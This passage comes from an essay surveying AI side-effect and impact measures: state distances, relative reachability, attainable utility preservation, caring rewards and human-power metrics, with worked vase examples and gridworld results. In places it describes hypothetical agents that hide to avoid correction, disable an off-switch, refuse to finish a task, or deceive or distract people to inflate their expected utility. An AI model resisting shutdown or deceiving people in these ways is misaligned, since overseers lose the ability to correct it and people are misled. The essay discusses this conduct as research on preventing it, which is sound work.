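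The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of variables. Suppose that a vase is certain to be intact if the AI is off and certain to be broken if it is on. If the vase is the only variable, R is 1, its highest possible value. If we add thirty unrelated yes-or-no variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, those variables have about a billion equally likely combinations. No state of all thirty-one variables then has a probability above about one in a billion, so R falls to about a billionth, even though the AI's effect on the vase is the same. Adding up the differences in probability across all states, instead of taking the largest, would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option. It is better suited to the AI they fear most, which would make one particular future very likely.

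Their use of probabilities also makes impact depend on what the AI can predict. In their example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. They do not want to call this high impact, because all sorts of trivial events could have swung the result. The formula gives the breakfast a low impact if the AI could not foresee its effect, but a high impact if the AI could work out how the voter would react, so the measure is partly position-dependent.

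Lindner and colleagues think this problem grows as agents improve. An agent with a powerful physics engine may foresee that nearly everything it does will alter the weather. If the penalty does not distinguish a change in the breeze from a hurricane, the agent will either do nothing or, with a lower λ, be able to cause serious damage. Coarse variables help only partly, because the weather is itself a coarse variable. An advanced system might also refine its own variables to make better predictions, and the designer would then no longer control the level of detail. In a discussion of *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one participant put "irrelevant factors" at the top of a list of concerns.

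Armstrong and Levinstein also tried to do without a list of variables. One of their proposals measures impact by how much randomly sampled data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. The less data it needs, the greater the impact. Another proposal compares the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their averages and peaks. But they acknowledge that those shapes depend on a metric, a rule for how far apart two worlds are. They hope that a wide variety of "natural" metrics would give similar answers, but this leaves open what makes a metric natural.

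### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that counting every property and giving them all the same weight makes everything equally similar to everything else.

Given n distinct things, a predicate is any way of dividing them into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. Any two of the things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² predicates, because a predicate that both satisfy can still include or exclude each of the other n − 2. By this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, which is why the result is called the ugly duckling theorem.

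Three states of the sunny room are enough to check it. In state A nothing has happened, in B the vase is broken, and in C the blinds are closed. Each row below gives an English phrase for one of the eight predicates.

| Predicate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room has a floor | yes | yes | yes |
| The blinds are open | yes | yes | no |
| The vase is intact | yes | no | yes |
| Exactly one thing has changed | no | yes | yes |
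| Nothing has changed | yes | no | no |
| The vase is broken | no | yes | no |
| The blinds are closed | no | no | yes |
| The room is on fire | no | no | no |

A and B share the floor and the open blinds. A and C share the floor and the intact vase. B and C share the floor and the fact that exactly one thing has changed. Every pair shares two predicates, so counting them gives no reason to say that breaking the vase changes the room more than closing the blinds.

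Logic does not rule out using "exactly one thing has changed" to describe the world, even though it looks like a cheat. Suppose a designer describes the room by asking whether the blinds are closed and whether exactly one thing has changed. The two answers also determine whether the vase is broken, so this description is as complete as the original object list. Breaking the vase changes one answer, while closing the blinds changes both.

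To get any other result, the designer has to count some predicates more than others. Leaving out a predicate is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the object list, the camera image and Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables are all choices of weights. The weights can produce almost any ranking. For example, if "striped" has enough weight, a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse.

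Logic alone cannot tell us which weighting to use, though the theorem doesn't show that all weightings are equally good. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that the importance of a feature varies with context and interest, which would make judgements of similarity depend on interests too. He also invented the best-known example of an unnatural category, "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Armstrong and Levinstein faced the same difficulty when they considered letting an AI learn what "low impact" means from situations in which a second AI was off. It might learn the rule "if the second AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which fits every case it has learned from. They wanted to exclude such categories but found no easy way to tell them from natural ones.

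### Whether physics could supply the weights

Physics might exclude the worst candidate descriptions. Williams expected any competent investigators to arrive at quantities such as mass and charge, and they would be unlikely to arrive at "exactly one thing has changed". Using such quantities would make the measure less dependent on one designer's concepts.

Physics does not specify how to weigh different physical quantities against each other when measuring impact. A physicist can report how much mass the robot moved, how much heat it released and how much disorder it created, but not how much heat should count as the same impact as moving a kilogram one metre across the floor.

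Using a single quantity avoids the exchange rate but gives strange results. Turner considered the total displacement of particles and objected that random events elsewhere in the universe would dominate it. Nearby displacements can be unimportant too. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been.

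Disorder looks more promising, because a broken vase does not reassemble itself, whereas anyone can reopen the blinds. Lindner and colleagues mention work by Rahaman and others on learning an "arrow of time" from the tendency of irreversible actions to leave an environment more disorderly. But a literal penalty on thermodynamic disorder would probably be larger for the heat from the robot's motors than for the broken vase. Physics may therefore be able to describe both states in absolute terms without determining how far apart they are.

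### Turner's case against world states

Turner came to believe that the whole approach, including his own whitelist, was mistaken. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) wrote that "Impact is in the eye of the beholder" and gave the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to the commuters it makes late and hardly matters to anyone else. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, part of the same series, he argued that impact is not primarily about how the world's state changes. He was trying to explain why people find some events a big deal.

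He begins with a dilemma for theories that equate impact with change in the world state. Such a theory has to describe that state in some ontology, a set of objects, properties and variables. If a person's ontology changes, the function that gives their sense of impact will either change too or stay the same.

If the distance between world states changes with the ontology used to describe them, then people who are confused about their ontology should also be confused about impact. Turner asks the reader to imagine receiving an unexpected $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of but still being able to go about the day. He predicts that the bonus would feel just as impactful as usual.

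If it doesn't change, then an ontological crisis, in which someone's picture of what exists breaks down, should not affect their sense of impact. Turner gives the example of a person who reads a physics textbook and concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles. He says such people become very unsure what is a big deal, because they no longer know whether there is anything of value for them to attain. He remembers having such a crisis himself, and says his sense of impact returned to normal afterward.

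In the third thought experiment, stars that nobody can ever reach are rearranged. This would be a huge change in the state of the world, but it would not matter to us. Turner grants that something has to be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but denies that this is enough.

He concludes that impact happens to agents. Objects and access to different states matter because of what they mean to someone, so he proposes to explain impact in terms of attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation.

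The bonus seems the weakest of the three cases. Someone who doesn't know what banknotes are made of can still have the concepts of money, salary and rent. A world-state theory written in those everyday terms would also predict that the bonus feels the same, so the example counts only against theories written in terms of fundamental constituents. The evidence about crises comes largely from one person's memory, and the crisis he describes concerned value as well as ontology. The stars are harder to dismiss. A defender of state distance can give them a weight of zero, but if the reason is that nobody cares about them, the weights now depend on people's interests. Turner anticipates a similar move and calls it his own theory "with extra steps".

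One can also accept Turner's account of human intuitions and still use a state distance as a practical safeguard. One commenter on the post would have preferred to generalise from situations where an AI might do something undesirable, instead of analysing what the English word "impact" means. Turner answered that the intuitions were clear and led to the behaviour he wanted from a low-impact AI. Another commenter pointed out that a change of state seems easier to calculate than an effect on human goals, which appears to require a detailed understanding of what people value. Turner agreed that inferring such effects directly seemed hard, but said that his theory was descriptive and that he had not yet discussed what to implement.

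### Two replies from the discussion

A third commenter thought Turner had misunderstood ontology. The commenter argued that when people learn about atoms, they translate concepts like "cat" and "vase" into the new terms, so the concepts stay meaningful and the state of the world remains well defined.

This is a fair point about vases, but defining a distance takes more than translating the names of objects into a new description. If the object list had one entry for the vase and the new description has an entry for every molecule, the designer must decide whether the molecules share the vase's original weight or each get a weight of their own. Only sharing the original weight preserves the old measure. Turner's example of the floor and tiles shows what can happen when each part gets its own weight.

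Translations can also be underdetermined. The discussion includes an example from property law, where owning land once meant owning everything above it "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody had needed to settle how far up that went until there were aeroplanes. People then revised the concept in a way that served their other aims, so their interests helped to decide the translation. (What a change of ontology does to an AI's objective is a separate problem.)

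In the other reply, a commenter asked how anyone knows that rearranging the stars is a huge change. An infinitely powerful computer could perhaps compare two complete descriptions of the universe, but real agents use simplified representations. Any useful agent will ignore the air molecules it displaces when it moves. If people are important to its plans, it will represent them prominently, and a distance measured in that representation will then give a sensible impact measure without extra work.

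This may well be right about the air molecules. It is less reassuring about people, because the commenter expects the agent to represent them only because it might need to kill them to attain its goals. The weights would reflect what helps or hinders the agent. A robot that moves boxes needs to represent the vase as an obstacle of a certain size, but it doesn't need to represent whether the vase was a grandmother's or came from a supermarket, or even, once the path is clear, whether it is broken.

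### Damage that the state leaves out

Surveys of the field suggest that real systems often have this limitation. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, observe that an agent's state may include only the features relevant to its task. They collected cases from news and scientific reports, including a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in. They also describe a self-driving car that has passed its safety tests but splashes pedestrians by driving through puddles at full speed, because its model covers travel time and collisions but not wet clothes.

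In each case, a distance between states would be of little use if the designer computed it from the agent's own representation. If the vacuum cleaner has one category for everything on the floor, sucking in hair counts as removing dust, which is its job. If no variable records whether pedestrians are wet, the penalty for splashing one is zero, and it stays zero with a larger λ or a better baseline.

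Saisubramanian and colleagues report that methods which minimise deviation from a baseline depend heavily on how accurately the state is represented. They add that methods based on auxiliary goals or future tasks assume the representation is good enough to calculate the deviations, so these methods do not apply directly where it fails to match the environment. Measuring changes in attainable utility instead of changes in the world state therefore does not by itself solve the problem of omitted features, because a robot that cannot represent wet clothes cannot calculate how they affect anyone's goals.

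The survey distinguishes this from another failure, in which an agent observes that it has scratched a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds. Adding variables to the state would not help in that case, because the state already includes the scratch and the agent lacks information about people's preferences.

Some of the remedies in the survey rely on a person to supply what the agent lacks. Zhang, Durfee and Singh had an agent treat a feature as locked whenever it was unsure whether it was allowed to change it. If the agent could not finish its task that way, it asked a human which features it was allowed to change. This works only for features the agent can represent. In another method, which the survey's authors developed, the agent learns a penalty from human feedback and may never observe the side effect itself. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein have also proposed leaving the agent's model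 as it is and letting the user rearrange the surroundings so that the agent does less harm. For example, the owner of the robot with the box could move the vase before the robot starts, but only if she anticipates the problem.

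## Measuring impact by what the acting system can still achieve

After breaking the vase, the robot can no longer put flowers in it, carry it to a shelf or leave it where it was. Closing the blinds doesn't limit the robot's options like this, because it can open them again. Several researchers have built impact measures on this difference. They score an action by how it changes the acting system's options, hoping this lets them avoid deciding how many pixels or list entries a broken vase should count for.

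### Relative reachability

An early version penalised the agent if it could no longer get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that one irreversible act already brings this penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. Their alternative, relative reachability, covers every state the agent might reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

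Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states in the set S. R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. Without discounting, this is the highest probability with which the agent could get from s to x. With discounting, it also shrinks with each step needed to reach x. For every state x, the formula subtracts R(s; x) from R(s′; x). The max keeps losses in reachability and replaces gains with zero, and dividing by |S| gives the average loss.

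Because gains count as zero, the agent cannot make up for losing access to one state by making another reachable. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future state. If an agent swapped the sushi on the conveyor belt for a vase, which then fell off and broke, its empowerment might be the same as before. Relative reachability would still register the loss of every state with an intact vase.

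Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reached almost the same measure by assuming that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. After the current task, their algorithm simulates a second one, in which the agent must reach a state picked uniformly at random. The sooner the agent could reach that state, the larger the bonus it earns. A robot that has broken the vase would earn no bonus on any task that needs the vase intact.

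By itself, this bonus would encourage interference, because a future task might involve the sushi that the hungry person is about to eat. So the algorithm also simulates a reference agent that did nothing during the first task, and it counts a future task only if both agents can complete it. Krakovna and colleagues showed that in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result, this method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

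### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed it for an agent whose reward function may be wrong. The designers can correct the reward later, but this will be no use if the agent has already destroyed whatever the correct goal required. Nobody knows in advance what the correct goal is, so the agent should preserve its ability to achieve many different goals. The method uses three formulas:

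PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task, and each i is an auxiliary goal, which the agent never has to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i, or how much the agent could achieve if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes in attainable utility across the auxiliary goals, and dividing by the scale expresses it as a fraction of what the agent could have achieved by waiting. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal per state and only losses counted.

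AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses, even though nobody minds if a robot becomes better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a factory robot to correct it, and it hides. Compared with doing nothing, hiding increases its attainable utilities, because a robot that is switched off can achieve nothing. If AUP penalized only losses, it would not penalize hiding.

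### One vase and four states

A small example shows what the two measures respond to. Suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room, a vase can be intact or broken, and nothing else varies. The robot is on the left and the vase is intact. The robot can move freely and can break the vase. There is no discounting, so a state counts as fully reachable however long it takes to reach.

| State | Reachable if the robot does nothing | Reachable after it breaks the vase | Reachable after it breaks the vase, with a repair tool |
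|---|---|---|---|
| Robot left, vase intact | yes | no | yes |
| Robot right, vase intact | yes | no | yes |
| Robot left, vase broken | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot right, vase broken | yes | yes | yes |

Without the tool, breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable. Relative reachability is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

Suppose AUP's auxiliary goals are "be on the left" and "vase intact", each worth 10 if the robot can attain it and 0 if not. If the robot does nothing, it can attain both, so the scale is 20. If it breaks the vase, it can still be on the left, but the value of the second goal drops from 10 to 0. Dividing this change of 10 by the scale of 20 also gives a penalty of 0.5, before the designer multiplies it by λ.

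If the robot instead has a tool that can restore the vase perfectly, it can reach all four states after the breakage and attain both goals, so both penalties are zero. Neither formula requires the robot to use the tool, so the owner may come home to the same shards as in the first case, where the robot was penalized.

Discounting changes this only slightly. If moving, breaking and repairing take one step each and the discount factor is 0.99, relative reachability is about 0.5 without the tool and 0.005 with it.

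The tool also illustrates a drawback of penalising gains. Suppose the vase is already broken, and somebody offers the robot the tool, which it must take now or never. Taking it raises "vase intact" from 0 to 10. The scale is now only 10, because a robot that did nothing could attain only the other goal, so the scaled penalty is 1. AUP therefore penalises taking the repair tool twice as heavily as it penalised breaking the vase, while relative reachability gives a score of zero. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in general terms, saying that penalising gains can do more than penalising losses to stop an agent making desirable changes.

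### Which dependence remains

Both measures are position-dependent, because changing what the robot could do changed the score while the vase, the room and the owner's wishes stayed the same. If the owner had the repair tool and the robot didn't, the penalty would go back to 0.5. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same observation about AUP and future tasks, which both protect the agent's own options. The scores can still belong in an absolute description, provided that it specifies the robot. (An agent might also keep its own options constant and build a second agent to do the work, which raises the separate question of which system the measure refers to.)

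These measures remove some concept-dependence. In the sunny room, a pixel count favoured breaking the vase over closing the blinds. With these measures and no discounting, closing the blinds scores zero whether the designer uses pixels or a list of objects, because the robot can undo it. Breaking the vase scores more than zero in any description that records the difference between a vase and its shards. Every pair of states is equally similar under Watanabe's theorem, but the theorem leaves out how one state can lead to another, and facts about what the robot can undo provide a way to tell those pairs apart.

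How far relative reachability rises above zero depends on which details the designer records. Suppose she records nine orientations of the intact vase, and the robot can turn it. There are now eighteen intact states and two broken ones, so the score after the breakage is 18/20, or 0.9. Suppose instead that she ignores orientation but records nine arrangements of the shards, which the robot can push around. There are now two intact states and eighteen broken ones, so the score is 2/20, or 0.1, even though the robot's abilities are the same in both cases. If she records nothing about the vase's condition, the score is zero.

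Averaging over all states also makes the score independent of the owner's interests. It stays the same if she stops caring about the vase, so it cannot distinguish an heirloom from a cheap replacement. If the description records only that there is an intact vase, then ordering another one online counts as repairing the broken one.

With AUP, the choice of goals can bring interests back into the measure. If the designer replaces "vase intact" with "be on the right", breaking the vase carries no penalty. If she keeps both original goals and adds "flowers in the vase" and "vase on the shelf", the robot loses 30 out of 40 and the penalty rises to 0.75. Somebody has to decide how many goals should involve vases, which is close to deciding how much vases matter.

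The designer could choose the goals at random. Suppose that each goal gives every state a random value between 0 and 1, and that its attainable utility is the value of the best state the robot can reach. The best of four states has an average value of 0.8 and the best of two has 0.67, so breaking the vase in the original room lowers average attainable utility by about 0.13. The drop is about 0.29 if the designer distinguishes nine orientations of the intact vase, and about 0.005 if she instead distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards. Nobody's wishes affected these figures, but the last two differ by a factor of nearly sixty because the designer divided up the states differently.

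Averaging over many goals removes the direct dependence on any one person's values, but the weighting those values would have supplied then comes from how the states are described or from whoever chooses the goals. Both groups of researchers suggest deliberately bringing some human values back in. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting each state, perhaps with human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others. Turner and colleagues imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned about those tasks as its auxiliary goals. The agent would then be penalized for anything that interfered with vases, cleanliness or the equipment, even if nobody had listed the particular accident.

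### Value impact and objective impact

Turner published AUP several months before the posts in which he argued that impact happens to agents, not to the state of the world. He also claimed in those posts that part of impact is objective, which sounds like a contradiction.

Turner divides impact into two parts. Value impact matters to agents with particular goals. For example, a robot that values pebbles and thinks obsidian blocks are worthless would be devastated if all its pebbles turned into obsidian, but most other agents would not mind. Objective impact matters to almost any agent in the same position, whatever its goals. If the sun exploded, nearly everyone on Earth, including the robot if it were there, would lose the ability to do nearly everything they wanted. Turner also draws an alien on a distant world, who sleeps through the explosion unaffected.

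He therefore uses "objective" in a narrower sense than Nagel or Williams. Objective impact is nearly free of interest-dependence, but the sleeping alien shows that it is still position-dependent. These two properties are compatible because a fact about an agent can hold for almost any goal the agent might have. This also helps explain why he thought random goals could work. Being switched off prevents an agent from achieving almost anything, so a measure based on almost any list of goals will detect it.

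However, "almost any" requires some way of counting goals, and the figures for the vase showed how much the choice can matter. It matters less for the exploding sun, because the people on Earth lose nearly everything under any count. Objective impact seems best defined for such disasters. A broken vase affects only some goals, so its place on the scale from value impact to objective impact depends on which goals are counted.

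Someone could also accept Turner's theory of why people find things impactful without accepting AUP as a design, or the reverse. The theory concerns a person's own goals and what they expect to be able to achieve. Turner stresses that impact in this sense is relative to what the person expected. Learning that the sun won't explode would be a big deal to us if we had grown up expecting it to. AUP compares a machine's ability to achieve goals it doesn't have with the ability it would have after doing nothing, whether or not anyone expected it to do nothing.

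The thought experiments in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, such as the $20,000 bonus, are evidence only about human intuitions. At most, they show that the owner's sense of loss depends on what she can still do, whereas AUP measures what the robot can still do. The design therefore also needs the assumption that protecting the robot's options will usually protect the options its designers care about. That assumption fails in the repair tool case.

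### The original gridworld comparisons

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, in 2018 and 2019. Krakovna and colleagues used an environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can also take a slightly longer route, pushing the box to the right, and can then push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state.

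The older penalty, based on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state, was therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent took the short one. The relative reachability penalty was lower for the push to the right, because more states remained reachable, so the agent took the longer route. A penalty on attainable utility worked equally well. The researchers averaged each result over 20 training runs after choosing the best of eight penalty weights.

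Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and ordinary Q-learning in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without causing a particular side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling its off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, while a hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1.

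They also changed one feature of AUP at a time. The full version uses the stepwise inaction baseline, counts gains as well as losses, and simulates several steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
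| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

AUP was the only method to pass all five tests, but this does not show that measuring impact by goals is better than measuring it by states. Relative reachability also differed from AUP in counting only losses and using the inaction baseline. The AUP variant that counted only losses also failed the off-switch test, and the variant that used the inaction baseline also failed the vase test. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it had AUP's other features.

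The off-switch result also depended on looking more than one step ahead. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so it could do nothing on the first and still disable the switch on the second. A one-step comparison therefore showed almost no difference between disabling the switch immediately and waiting. Turner and colleagues work through a version in which the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch on the first step is 1, when it should be about 250. Simulating inaction over the following steps corrects this, but only if the agent's model predicts those steps accurately, as the planning agents' perfect models did.

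The most surprising result was that random goals worked. As few as five were enough, although none had been chosen to resemble "don't push the crate into the corner". Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

The evidence supports this for the five gridworlds. But a state in those worlds was little more than the positions of the agent and one or two objects that the researchers had included because they mattered. A random goal over such states almost certainly depends on where the crate is. In a description full of shard arrangements, most of what a random goal depends on would be irrelevant. Later work in larger environments took its auxiliary goal from a learned encoding of the scene, which raises the question of what the encoder represents.

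Their results also show a less welcome effect of position-dependence. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve nothing. The measure therefore counted finishing the task as a total loss of attainable utility, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished, regardless of the state in which it would have left the world.

### Self-imagination and later work

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses random goals in a setting where avoiding damage is sometimes wrong. The setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the paper's gridworlds, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. Vats stand along the way, sometimes with a person trapped inside, and the reward has no term for either. If the agent walks into a vat,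 it is stuck until the episode ends.

The researchers call their method self-imagination. The agent learns from its own experience how well it could achieve a set of random goals, and is penalised when an action reduces those values compared with doing nothing. Unlike AUP, the penalty does not count gains. None of the six environments has an off-switch, so Turner and colleagues' reason for counting gains did not apply. A second term, which the researchers call empathy, calculates the same learned values from the other person's position, rewarding actions that increase them and penalising actions that reduce them.

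In the simplest environment, with one empty vat in the way, an agent with no extra terms left the vat standing in only about 4% of late training episodes. With the side-effect penalty alone, it left the vat standing in 99.5%. But when the vat contained a person, the agent with the same penalty rescued them in only 0.3% of episodes. With both terms, it rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes and still left an empty vat standing in 99.2%.

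The side-effect penalty doesn't count the trapped person's options, so it gives the agent no reason to help. Calculating the penalty from the person's position would not have been enough, because they are also trapped in the baseline where the agent does nothing, so a penalty on losses would be zero. The rescue depends on rewarding gains. The empathy term also assumes that a situation would affect the person as it would affect the agent. This works for being stuck in a vat, which the agent has experienced, but it would not reveal why the owner cares about her grandmother's vase. To capture that, a measure would need to track which of her own goals she can still achieve.

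Tong and colleagues say their environments are not complex enough. The agent sees the entire seven-by-five grid, and the other person never moves.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with any scoring functions the designer chooses. It also adjusts λ while the system is running, using conformal methods. These are statistical techniques that can keep a long-run error rate near a chosen level without assuming much about the data. They provide a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur over time, which the original AUP, with its fixed λ, did not offer. The designer still has to say which outcomes are undesirable, and that choice reflects interests even if the scoring functions are as neutral as random goals.

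## Measuring impact by what it means for the people affected

AUP and relative reachability can overlook harm to a vase's owner, as in the case of the unused repair tool, because both measure what the robot can do. A designer could instead measure what the owner can do, or how well things will turn out for her. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), for example, defines negative side effects by their effect on the agency of other agents. The designer then needs more information, because the score depends on what the owner wants and knows, and on how her losses compare with other people's.

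### A share in other people's rewards

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the robot's own reward. In their basic set-up, the robot works alone until its task ends, and then other agents use the same environment, following habits they acquired earlier. Throughout the task, the robot earns α₁ times its ordinary reward. On the step that ends the task, it also earns

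γ × α₂ × Σ_V P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the robot leaves behind, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Each V is a value function that might belong to someone who comes later, and V(s′) is the total reward that person could expect from s′ onwards. Since the right value function is unknown, the robot averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent is an ordinary selfish one if α₂ is zero, and ignores its own reward if α₁ is zero.

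They tested the idea in a gridworld inspired by the game Minecraft, where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with a single key. In one version both agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ close to zero, the first agent left with the key, and the second could not finish. Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so the first agent returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent also let the second use the key first. The first agent then scored 8 points less and the second 8 more, so the total stayed the same.

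The repair tool causes less trouble for this measure. V(s′) depends on the state that the owner comes home to, so an unused tool doesn't improve the robot's score unless she can get the robot to use it. The measure is still position-dependent, but it now depends on the owner's position. It is also interest-dependent, because an heirloom and a cheap replacement can receive different scores. To score them differently, the robot has to be told which one she values more. Alamdari and colleagues do not try to say how a designer would obtain realistic value functions, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possibilities.

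Like AUP, this reward can give an agent an incentive not to finish its task. If the robot predicts that other people will fare badly after it stops, it can avoid the deduction by never stopping. The researchers proved that this cannot happen under certain conditions, which include the robot losing some reward at every step and valuing future reward as much as immediate reward.

### Changes in what people know

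A robot can leave every object intact and still make its owner worse off, for example by putting a vase in a cupboard where she won't look. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) study epistemic side effects, which are changes that an AI system causes in what others know or believe and that its objective did not specify. The result may be a false belief, as when someone eats the cake in the fridge and a housemate still expects to have it after dinner, or ignorance, such as no longer knowing where the vase is. Even true beliefs can lead to harm. In one example, Bob wrongly believes that a mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there and gets infected.

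To account for this, the researchers replace V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is the history of what the person has observed. The history determines what the person will do, while the outcome of those actions also depends on the state. If the owner last saw the vase on a shelf, she will go to the shelf first, wherever the vase is now.

In their kitchen gridworld, a robot cooks with utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. A human later comes in to fetch one or the other, and cannot see inside closed cupboards. A robot without the extra reward put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. A human who wanted the dishes lost 7 points as a result, and a human who would only ever check one cupboard never finished. Another robot had the extra reward but assumed the human could see everything, so it put everything in the right-hand cupboard, where a human who knew about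 the move could have reached things in fewer steps. The actual human lost a point looking for utensils in their old place. Only the robot that considered what the human had observed put each item back where it belonged, which lost it 4 points.

In another test, an open cupboard would have let the human see expired food. The human would have noticed the food but not the date, eaten it and fallen ill, so the robot shut the door. The outcome was good, but the robot achieved it by keeping the human ignorant of the food. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not penalise false beliefs directly. It discourages them only when they reduce the human's expected reward.

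### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to do without information about what particular people want. They measure a person's power by how many goals the person could achieve, and express it in bits:

W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

V(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g from state s if they tried, allowing for their own mistakes and for what the robot and other people will do. Because the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, reliable options count for more. The researchers use ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

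The robot's whole objective is to increase people's power. This objective has no baseline, so it is not strictly an impact measure, but a designer could penalise reductions in people's power. Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated human, where a locked door blocked the human's way. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside.

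In the earlier example of the room with four states, we can count the owner's options instead. If each state is a possible goal and she can bring about any of them, she has 2 bits of power. When the robot breaks the vase, she drops to 1 bit. If the robot has the repair tool and will mend the vase when she asks, she returns to 2 bits (ignoring the delay). If it has the tool but won't mend the vase, she stays at 1 bit, although AUP's penalty is zero in both cases.

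The count still depends on how the designer divides up the states. If the designer distinguishes nine orientations of the intact vase, the owner loses about 3.3 bits when it breaks, but if the designer instead distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, she loses about 0.15. Heitzig and Potham recognise that single states make poor goals, partly because the result would behave badly when someone refines the model. They hope to derive a better list of goals from the generic human goals that language models have learned. The measure would then depend on what people typically care about, and breaking a vase would matter only if it affected something on the list.

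### Wentworth's dilemma

Any measure of a person's prospects has to use either the person's own estimate or someone else's. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explained why both options cause problems in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*.

A person's utility function, u, applies to X, the variables in that person's model of the world. People decide what to do using E[u(X)], the utility they expect given their beliefs. But some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is someone who believes in ghosts and cares about the ghosts' happiness.

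A system that tries to preserve the highest E[u(X)] the believer could attain will do well as long as the believer can take actions that would convince them that many ghosts are happy, such as attending a fake séance. The measure therefore rewards deception. Turner agreed, and added the example of someone about to drive off a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, they will notice the cliff and lower their estimate of what they can still achieve, so a system that protects the estimate has a reason to distract them.

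Suppose instead that the system tries to preserve u(X) itself. It then has to know which real events would make ghosts happier, but no real event would. It could treat the believer's wish as impossible to satisfy, or substitute something related, such as candles burning in the hall, but the believer's utility function doesn't determine which it should do.

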